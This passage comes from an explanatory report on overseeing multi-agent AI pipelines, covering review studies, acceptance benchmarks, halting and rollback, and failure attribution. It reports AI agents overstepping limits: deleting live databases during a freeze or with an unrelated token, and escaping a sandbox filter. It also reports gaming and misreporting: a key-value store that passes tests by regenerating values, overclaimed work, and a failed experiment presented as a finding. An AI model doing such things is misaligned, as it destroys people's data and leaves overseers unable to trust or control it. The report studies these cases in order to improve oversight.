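In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One job was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. In another job, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained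 only two items.

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a "specification", which lists what the answer must satisfy and what the agent assumed. The ranking is tentative because each summary came with different tasks. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. That explanation fits the heat-pump run well, since a flowchart from market research to forecast to recommendation would look sensible even with 500,000 in the first box.

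In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the old display with one that linked the specification to the full trace. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% (37 of 48), which is too small a gain to mean much.

The paper's averages show that those two extra judgements came from correct answers. People rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but the new one made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average of 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

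A likely reason is that the new display used the agent's own trace to mark each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. A display like this makes the pipeline's account quicker to read but adds no independent evidence. People also tended to check the parts with clear answers, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

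The study was small, and it may understate how much a better display can help, because participants could use the web and many redid the task. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life. Participants valued the list of assumptions. In the heat-pump report, such a list would show that the agents had assumed a distributor.

### How often finished work is good enough

An accurate report can still fall short of what an employer would accept. Epoch AI tests this by giving models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On average, the two best models met 65% of the items on the grading list.

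Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected or returned each piece if an employee had submitted it. Their clearest example is a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. The agent set the models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The data were real, but the conclusion was wrong, and somebody would have to look at the set-up to find out.

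In a later round with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong again found that none met the employee standard. However, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task used in the first round because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. Removing tasks that models can do makes them look less useful than they are.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, video, data analysis and product design. Its 240 projects come from freelancers who had already completed them, in a median of 11.5 hours each. Three evaluators compare the agent's version of each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

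The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest scores, which are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out less than a year earlier, so progress has been fast, and current models may well do better.

Many of the early agents' failures would be obvious to a client. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files (some failed in more than one way). Other failures are easier to miss. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced the picture was crude and malformed, but a reviewer had to open the 3D file to discover this.

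The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The center adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% accepted by people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help a company choose between pipelines, but it accepts too much work that people reject to be relied on for judging a particular deliverable.

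On the Remote Labor Index, agents did not do worse on projects that took professionals longer, so the length of a job does not indicate how closely to check the deliverable.

The heat-pump report is probably more likely to succeed than the average project on the index, where even the early agents had some success with report writing and data retrieval. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. That is nearly five times the best rate on the index, but the two tests use different models, tasks and scoring, and Mercor's doesn't include drawing tasks like the index's bathroom designs. Even if three-quarters of market-entry reports were good enough, the manager would still need to know whether hers was one of them.

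### Why passing the tests doesn't settle it

Software can check some deliverables mechanically. It can verify every step of a formal proof or run a program on thousands of test inputs. No comparable check exists for a recommendation to enter the Polish market, which is one of the main reasons to trust a pipeline more with code than with strategy. But a mechanical check only compares the product with a written requirement, and the requirement may be wrong.

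*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test. However, the test values followed a predictable pattern, and the new version regenerated them on request instead of storing them, so it would have been useless to anyone with real data.

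Krentsel and colleagues identify two gaps that made this possible. The "requirement gap" is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written down that the store must keep the values it receives, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought to. The "model gap" is the difference between the conditions assumed in a test and those in the real world, where values don't follow a pattern.

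A formal proof wouldn't close either gap, because it relies on the same requirements and assumptions. It can show only that the program meets the written requirements in every case the assumptions allow, which a test suite usually can't show.

Both gaps can affect the heat-pump report. Suppose the manager's acceptance criteria require a source and a year for every market figure. The figure of 500,000 passes because it has both, but she never wrote that the market size must count annual sales, since that was obvious to her. The forecast may also assume that today's subsidies will last five years. If the Polish government ended them sooner, the forecast would be wrong even if every formula were right.

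Krentsel and colleagues' remedy is to watch how the product behaves in use, revise the requirements and run the work again. A software company can do this by releasing a change to a few users and withdrawing it if something breaks. This is much harder with market entry, because the evidence may take years to arrive and cost millions, so the manager must learn more from her review before anyone acts on the report.

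Their paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often either gap causes a failure. Tests are still useful even if their argument is right. When software can check the formulas, the manager can spend her time on the assumptions, where her knowledge of heat pumps is most useful.

### An acceptance procedure for the heat-pump report

The manager can't repeat all the research, so she should focus on the parts the decision depends on. The table lists six checks and the errors each would miss.

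| Check | What the manager does | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Compares the recommendation and its assumptions with the criteria she set before the run | A need she never wrote down |
| Deciding figures | Changes the spreadsheet's inputs to see which ones reverse the recommendation | A factor that the spreadsheet leaves out |
| Sources | Opens the source of each deciding figure and reads the sentence it came from | A source that is itself wrong |
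| Forecast | Recalculates the final year from the figures in the sources | A bad assumption, such as the 2% market share |
| Other claims | Checks a random sample against their sources | Most isolated errors |
| Account | Compares the work that the pipeline reports with the trace | Careless reading of a page that an agent did open |

Suppose the company keeps 10% of its Polish revenue after the costs of making and selling each unit, and running a Polish operation costs €2 million a year (both figures are invented). It breaks even at €20 million of revenue, or 4,000 units at €5,000 each. With a 2% share, that requires a market of 200,000 units a year. The report's figure of 500,000 is far above that and the true figure of 80,000 is far below it, so the recommendation depends on the market size. She can confirm this by typing 200,000 into the spreadsheet as the market size. If the forecast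 doesn't change, somebody has typed in the results instead of calculating them, much like the bathroom picture that didn't come from the 3D model.

She then opens the source, reads "installed in homes" and finds the error, though later than she would have at the handoff.

Recalculating the forecast reveals the error only if she starts from the sales figure on the original page, which gives €8 million. If she starts from the market size in the report, she gets €50 million again, and the match with the spreadsheet makes the error look more credible.

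The other claims matter less individually, so checking a sample is enough. Suppose the report contains 80 of them and she checks 15 at random. If six are false, she has about a 73% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, her chance is 19%. Finding no false claims in the sample is therefore decent evidence that the agents weren't careless throughout, but poor evidence that every claim is right. If she does find a false one, she should check more claims before accepting the report, because there are probably others.

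Software can do most of the comparison between the account and the trace, using the method from OverclaimBench. The software takes a distinctive line from each source listed in the report and searches the tool results for it. If the line isn't there, the agents may never have opened the page. A match proves only that part of the page reached an agent. The search has to include the subagents' records, which some systems store separately. It also has to use the trace itself, because an agent's summary of the trace could contain the same overclaims as the account.

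### What the procedure would miss

Omissions are the hardest errors to find. The trace shows which searches the researcher ran and which pages it set aside, but not what a better search would have found. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study had the same difficulty. One participant could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent had searched thoroughly. The manager can reduce this risk by getting one important figure from outside the pipeline, for instance by asking a Polish trade association for last year's sales. A separate figure would also expose an error in the source, which tracing cannot do.

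She may also lack the knowledge to judge what she finds. She would recognise an absurd sales figure, but a misreading of Polish subsidy law could pass all six checks unless a specialist looked at it. The checks also can't determine how much risk her company should take.

None of these studies tested such a procedure as a whole, so its catch rate is unknown. Completing it could make her overconfident, as the redesigned display did. She should record which claims she checked and which she didn't, so that the directors who read the report don't take her approval as a guarantee of everything in it.

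The procedure might take two hours, which is very little for a decision about entering a country. But if the pipeline makes reports so easy to produce that the company orders one for every market in Europe, checking thirty reports would take 60 hours. Software can compare accounts with traces and test formulas with little extra effort, but a person still has to read the source sentences and question the assumptions. If nobody has time for that, the company would do better to order fewer reports than to skip those checks.

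## Stopping, correcting and undoing a run

The heat-pump manager may discover the sales error while the analyst is halfway through the forecast and another agent is writing to a distributor. She can pause the run, redirect it, stop it or undo part of what it has done. A product may put all four behind one "stop" button, but each requires the system to do something different.

| Intervention | What it should achieve | What can go wrong |
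|---|---|---|
| Pause | No agent starts a new step, and the harness saves all the work so far | Steps already under way finish anyway, and deadlines pass |
| Redirect | Every agent that used the wrong fact or plan gets the new one and redoes the affected work | One agent keeps working from the old version |
| Stop | Agents, scheduled jobs and outside services all cease work on the project | Something outside the pipeline carries on |
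| Undo | Files, accounts and outside parties are back where they were | Some effects have no reverse |

### Getting the order to every agent

Pausing a run rarely stops everything. Temporal's *See what’s happening. Control what happens next*, a 2026 guide to software that coordinates long-running processes, describes a pause that stops the system from starting new steps or retrying failed ones, though steps already under way can still finish and timers keep running. In the heat-pump run, an email already on its way to the mail server would still go out. If the orchestrator had planned to use an industry average unless a distributor replied by five o'clock, the deadline could pass during the pause, and the forecast would use the average when work resumed.

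A pause also has to be enforced, because an agent can ignore an instruction to stop. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025). The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, but the agent evidently still had the access to make them.

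Redirecting a run is harder than pausing it because the correction has to reach everything the error affected. If the manager tells the orchestrator that annual sales are 80,000, not 500,000, the analyst has to rebuild the forecast, the editor has to rewrite the text, and any agent profiling distributors for the larger market should probably start again. The system can do this reliably only if it records which results each agent used. An agent in the middle of a step may also finish it with the old figure. Similarly, when an operator changes a step's settings in Temporal's software, the current attempt keeps the old settings and the new ones apply from the next attempt. The software doesn't record these changes in the process's event history, so anyone relying on that history alone would miss them.

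The order of shutdown matters when stopping a run. If the manager ends only the analyst's session, the orchestrator may treat this as a failed task and start a replacement. If she ends only the orchestrator, the specialists may keep working. It is safer to block new tasks first, then end the running agents and cancel anything scheduled, such as the regular wake-ups that Paperclip uses. Actions already queued with outside services have to be cancelled separately. For example, a mailing service may hold three messages for tomorrow morning, and it will send them even if every agent has stopped.

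Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation can control the whole system on its own only when it governs every agent in it. If a distributor's agent has already received an enquiry and started preparing an offer, the manager can ask the distributor to drop the offer, but she can't stop the agent herself.

Finally, the system should leave a list that marks each task as finished, not started, cancelled or uncertain. A task is uncertain if, for example, an agent has sent a payment for a market database but the run stops before the confirmation arrives. Somebody then has to ask the seller or the bank whether the payment went through, because a rerun that repeats it may pay twice, and a rerun that skips it may wait for data that nobody has bought.

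### How experienced users step in

People who use agents a lot seem to rely less on approving each step and more on interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured this in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

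Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. That is plausible, though Anthropic also mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so beginners started out working that way.

The comparison may also partly reflect differences between the users themselves. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the rise in interruptions, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting. The study also doesn't measure whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

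Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
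| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The manager needed to see a choice between approaches when the orchestrator picked a distributor. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

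### When nobody is watching

This style of supervision depends on someone being present during the run. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was typically back in control within a minute. In early January 2026, only about one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. If the heat-pump run takes an hour, it will be longer than almost every turn in the study, and the manager will probably be doing something else.

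She then can't notice that an agent is stuck or see its questions, so the pipeline has to wait for her or guess. Waiting is better for a question such as "distributor or factory?", since a wrong guess would waste the rest of the run, but she may come back to find that nothing has happened since ten past nine. A sensible pipeline would send the question to her phone and let the agents continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

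The most complex tasks, which most resemble a pipeline, already seem to get the least human involvement. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was.

Anthropic notes that software is also unusually suited to occasional supervision because people can test it and compare versions before release. The heat-pump manager has no such tests.

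### What a central halt does

An overseer who notices a problem still needs a working way to stop the run. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that on 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

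OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The research safeguards include a central halt that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halt system, which connects every research job that uses a model.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. Monitoring software sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software running the model refuses requests by default, which also stops the jobs.

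The 35 seconds start when a person decides to intervene or the monitoring software triggers a halt. If a 35-second halt had begun as soon as the staff member acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have been stopped a little under 16 minutes after its first successful query, instead of more than two and a half hours after it. Noticing the problem would have taken nearly all of those 16 minutes.

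A central halt suits a system with many agents because nobody has to find each agent to stop it. Every agent needs model output to continue, so cutting off that output stops the orchestrator, the specialists and their subagents, as long as all their requests carry the same job ID. Control Room is for OpenAI's own research, and OpenAI handles its public services separately, so the heat-pump company can't use it. But the company could get part of the effect by giving each run its own access key and cancelling that key in an emergency.

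Halting an agent stops it from deciding on new actions, but doesn't by itself end a program it has already started. A script that sends one email every minute can keep sending them without further model output. Halting also doesn't restore a deleted file, recall a sent message or return a payment. It can leave things in a worse state than either finishing or never starting, for example if the agent has moved only half of the company's cost files to a new folder.

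### Rollback, compensation and staging

Rollback returns a run to an earlier snapshot, which typically contains the agents' messages, notes and plan, and perhaps their working files. It doesn't reverse anything outside the snapshot, such as sent emails or completed payments, and a deleted file is still missing unless a separate backup exists. The restored agents have no record of what they did after the snapshot, so they may do it again. Temporal's guide warns that resetting a process in its product keeps the progress before the chosen point but may run later steps a second time, including a payment or a shipment request. One remedy is to keep a log of outside actions, exclude it from rollback, and have the software check it before every payment or email.

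A restored run is also likely to repeat a faulty plan, such as one that still includes "profile five distributors". This is partly why restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

Compensation deals with actions that have already left the system. It is a new action meant to offset an old one, such as a refund for a payment or a cancellation for a booking. Database engineers pair each step T with a compensating step C. If three steps have finished and the fourth fails, the software runs

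T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

Compensation works in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Suppose the pipeline has bought a market database, booked a call with a distributor and emailed that distributor the expected sales volume. Compensation would mean sending a correction, cancelling the call and asking for a refund. The seller may refuse the refund, and the correction won't make the distributor forget the first email and may well draw attention to it.

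Somebody should choose the clean-up steps before the run, because an agent that improvises them can do more damage than the original mistake. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a case at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. A Claude Code agent deleted the live database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The cloud provider AWS restored the data within 24 hours. The user, Grigorev, responded by keeping more backups in more places, testing every day that he could restore them, and adding protection against deletion, none of which involved the agent.

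Staging holds a run's outward effects until release, so there is no need to undo them if the run is stopped before then. The agents write their emails to an outbox and prepare payments without making them. If the manager stops the run, she deletes the outbox. Some systems carry out a staged action only when a person releases it, while others carry it out after a delay unless a person cancels it. A delay is more convenient, but it helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

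Staging works poorly when a task depends on a real response. If the forecast needs distributors' actual margins and the email requesting them is held in the outbox, the manager has to either read the email and release it early or accept an estimate.

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run with 500 tool calls would still average four irreversible actions, and even one can cause lasting harm.

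### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment. When some login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full control of the account. In nine seconds, one request erased the live data and the backups kept on the same volume.

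Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but Railway's software accepted the deletion request because the token was valid. The agent had written safety rules. When asked afterwards why it had done this, it produced a "confession" quoting a rule against destructive commands unless the user requests them. That rule was about Git, a tool for managing versions of code. Its intent clearly covers databases too, but a written rule for an agent can't stop a hosting provider from carrying out the agent's request. The confession is also poor evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a model can write a convincing explanation of almost anything after the fact.

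Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then there was nothing left to stop. Even a halt that took 35 seconds would have come too late.

On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to fix.

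More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the data was back, apparently in full. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

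Railway already staged some deletions. A volume deleted through its website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and delayed the deletion of backups as well. In a separate post, Abdelwahab outlines the software behind the delay, which calculates when a deletion is due and waits by default.

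The two accounts disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the website didn't make the choice obvious. They may be referring to different kinds of limits. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, not in what they can do there, so a project token for managing domains might still have been able to delete that project's data.

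Crane also wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would help, but the owner might still approve something harmful, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the dangerous commands they saw. For deletions, a delay looks like better protection, because someone who clicks past a warning will still notice an empty database. Nothing similar would alert the heat-pump manager if an email gave a distributor the company's unit costs, so the manager still needs to approve emails before the software sends them.

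## Who is responsible for the result

Suppose nobody catches the sales error and the heat-pump company enters Poland. On the invented figures used earlier, it sells 1,600 units a year, keeps €0.8 million of the revenue and spends €2 million on its Polish operation, so it loses €1.2 million a year. The trace may show the directors where the report went wrong, but who should answer for it also depends on what each person or company could have known, could have changed and had agreed to do.

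### Finding the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test whether language models can do this. The dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and is the source of most of the failed runs examined earlier. Its labels mark the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have avoided the failure. In the heat-pump run, that is probably the step where the market researcher wrote "500,000 units a year".

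Three experts read the logs and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took them about 84 hours in total. Each was unsure of about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models then attempted the same task by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowing it to the half they judged to contain the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. The figure for steps is lower partly because a run has far more steps than agents, so a guess at the step is much less likely to be right.

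Two methods have since done much better than those figures on Who&When. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which steps used which earlier results, then follow suspicious steps forwards and backwards. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) also turned the trace into a map, which a model explored while checking the original log. Two other tests are less encouraging. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 long failed runs in which the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to rank the steps of a run and tested it on natural failures and on errors that researchers had inserted.

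| Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams only, Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One only, Bakish and colleagues | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Long runs, Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Inserted errors, Duan and colleagues | not given here | 90.9% |
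| Natural failures, Duan and colleagues | not tested | 27.1% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the methods used different models and some could see the correct answer to the original question. But the drop from 90.9% to 27.1% is a good reason to ask what kind of failure any high score was measured on. Inserted errors tend to stand out from the rest of the run in a way that natural ones may not.

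Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. On the automatically assembled teams, the original methods found the exact step in at most about 25% of cases. Claude Opus 5 found it in 46.4% of cases from the raw log alone and in 55.2% with the map.

Naming the right agent 72% of the time is useful for debugging, because an engineer who investigates the wrong agent loses only an hour. That level of accuracy would be a poor basis for deciding which supplier pays €1.2 million.

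### Whether there is one step to blame

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents to check whether any action had made the goal unreachable. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained such an action. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the job. By convention, the failure label for such a run goes near the end, where the agent stopped. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on the collections they examined.

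The heat-pump report could fail in the same way if it left out the cost of training Polish installers. No agent would have made a mistake at a particular step. Somebody would be at fault only if they were responsible for including that cost, and reviewers can't tell that from the trace unless it records who was responsible for what.

Researchers also disagree about which error to blame for a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point where failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If a checker was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and didn't, they blame the checker. Under the Who&When definition, the research agent that misread the page is responsible for the Polish figure whatever the other agents did. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a reviewer with instructions to open the sources would be responsible instead.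 The reviewer in our example had instructions only to compare the text with the spreadsheet, so the research agent would still be responsible. Even experts who share a definition don't always agree. On Chen and colleagues' 220 failures, agreement before discussion was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

A transcript shows what happened, but identifying the cause of a failure also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event should test the claim by restoring the run to a saved state, changing only the disputed part of what the agent sees, and letting the run continue. The heat-pump company could restore the run to the handoff, replace 500,000 with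 80,000 and see whether the recommendation changes. It should do this several times with each figure, because the agents may not behave the same way twice.

The restored run also has to match the original. In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiments, copies restored from a snapshot always agreed with each other but differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases, or 20 of 24 when tools failed more often. The snapshot had left out the position of a random-number generator. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched. The final outcome was the same in every case, so a company that compared only outcomes would have missed the mismatches. The experiment didn't use a language model, and an exact replay may not be possible with a model hosted by another company.

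### What the record must hold

Attributing a failure is more reliable when the logs record both what each agent received and what it wrote. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be attributed reliably because the logs show only what agents wrote. In their own collection, which has both, a model found the exact step in about 30% of cases, compared with 19% without the agents' inputs. Handoffs between agents are particularly informative. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) used them, together with numbers and phrases that recur across steps, to choose which parts of a trace a model should read in detail. This method was more accurate than having the model read everything, and it cost less.

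Research collections mostly leave out people because the systems in them ran without human involvement. A record used to decide who is responsible must also include permissions and approvals.

| Entry | Heat-pump example | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation: who gave which task to whom, in the exact words | The orchestrator asks for "market size" without saying annual sales | Whether the fault lay in the instruction or the work |
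| Inputs: everything the agent received | The full text of the web page | Whether the agent could have known better |
| Evidence: the source and original wording of each figure | "500,000 installed in homes" | Where the meaning changed |
| Permissions: each agent's access and who granted it | The analyst may read unit costs, by the orchestrator's grant | Who made a harmful action possible |
| Versions: model, harness, prompts and specialist package | A market researcher from an outside supplier, updated last week | Which company's product was running |
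| Approvals: who approved what, when, and what the screen displayed | The manager approved a plan that didn't mention a distributor | Whether the approval was an informed one |
| Interruptions: crashes, blocked actions and human changes | The harness printed an answer after a crash | Whether any agent wrote the result at all |

Delegation transfers authority as well as work, so the record should show each transfer, including those between agents. It should identify each agent by a code, and agents shouldn't be able to change either the code or the record. One agent renamed its account after a colleague, and an investigator relying on a log of display names would have gone to the wrong person.

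The approvals entry is the one companies are most likely to keep badly. "Approved by A. Nowak, 14:02" proves very little about oversight if she was answering her fortieth request of the hour and the screen showed her one line of code.

### The responsibility gap

A trace can show that an error came from the market research agent, but the agent is software and can't pay damages or resign. Somebody has to explain what happened, somebody has to bear the loss, and somebody may deserve blame, but they need not be the same person.

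In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines there may be nobody to blame. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, runs as follows:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has this control as long as the machine works as its manual describes. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible.
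3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or prevent a particular action.
4. So for a growing class of actions, nobody is fairly responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor so long that he misses a meeting. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

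The third premise needs a small change to fit a pipeline, because the models usually don't learn during a run. But they are still unpredictable enough that neither the manager nor the developer could have foreseen the researcher misreading that sentence on that page.

The dispute is about the first premise, and whether control has to extend to the particular mistake. I think it doesn't, or at least the way we ordinarily blame people for carelessness suggests it doesn't. A manager who knows that agents sometimes misread sources, and who takes a report to the board without opening any of its sources, made a choice she controlled. Matthias allows something similar when he says a lift maker might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, though he treats that as a separate matter.

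Matthias also considers having an expert check the machine's work. He rejects this for his example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because the system is meant for places without an expert. The heat-pump company's manager, by contrast, knows the trade and can open a web page. Where checking is practical, the responsibility gap covers only the errors that no reasonable check would have found. Those errors seem comparable to Matthias's example of a Mars vehicle lost in a sandstorm, where nobody is to blame and the remaining question is who bears the cost.

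### Many hands

A pipeline involves many people, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he explains that a person is responsible for an outcome if her act or omission helped to cause it and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. In a large organisation, many people each contribute a little, and few of them know enough or have enough power to prevent the result. Blaming individuals then seems unfair, but blaming only the organisation treats careless and careful people alike.

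Thompson thinks individuals escape responsibility too easily. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" can't be a valid excuse, because everyone involved could offer it and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is no excuse either if the person should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she couldn't have foreseen the specific one. Describing the outcome narrowly also makes it easier to assign responsibility. It is hard to say who caused the failure in Poland, but fairly easy to say who switched off the approval of new agents.

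He accepts that this has a limit, since the individual faults behind a disaster may add up to much less than the harm. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The Polish report looks like a case of fragmented responsibility. The manager wrote a vague brief, the pipeline's maker let the source's wording disappear at the handoff, and the directors didn't ask where the number came from.

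Thompson's remedy is "design responsibility", in which an organisation names specific people to monitor its structure and correct defects before they cause harm, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These people need both independence and knowledge, which are hard to combine because those who know a system best tend to depend on the people who run it. For the heat-pump company, this would mean putting one person in charge of the pipeline's checkpoints, permissions and records, with the power to change them. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on how many reports the pipeline produces.

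### Control, and blame without control

In a different reply to Matthias, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that people can control a system without directing each action, provided it meets two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour.

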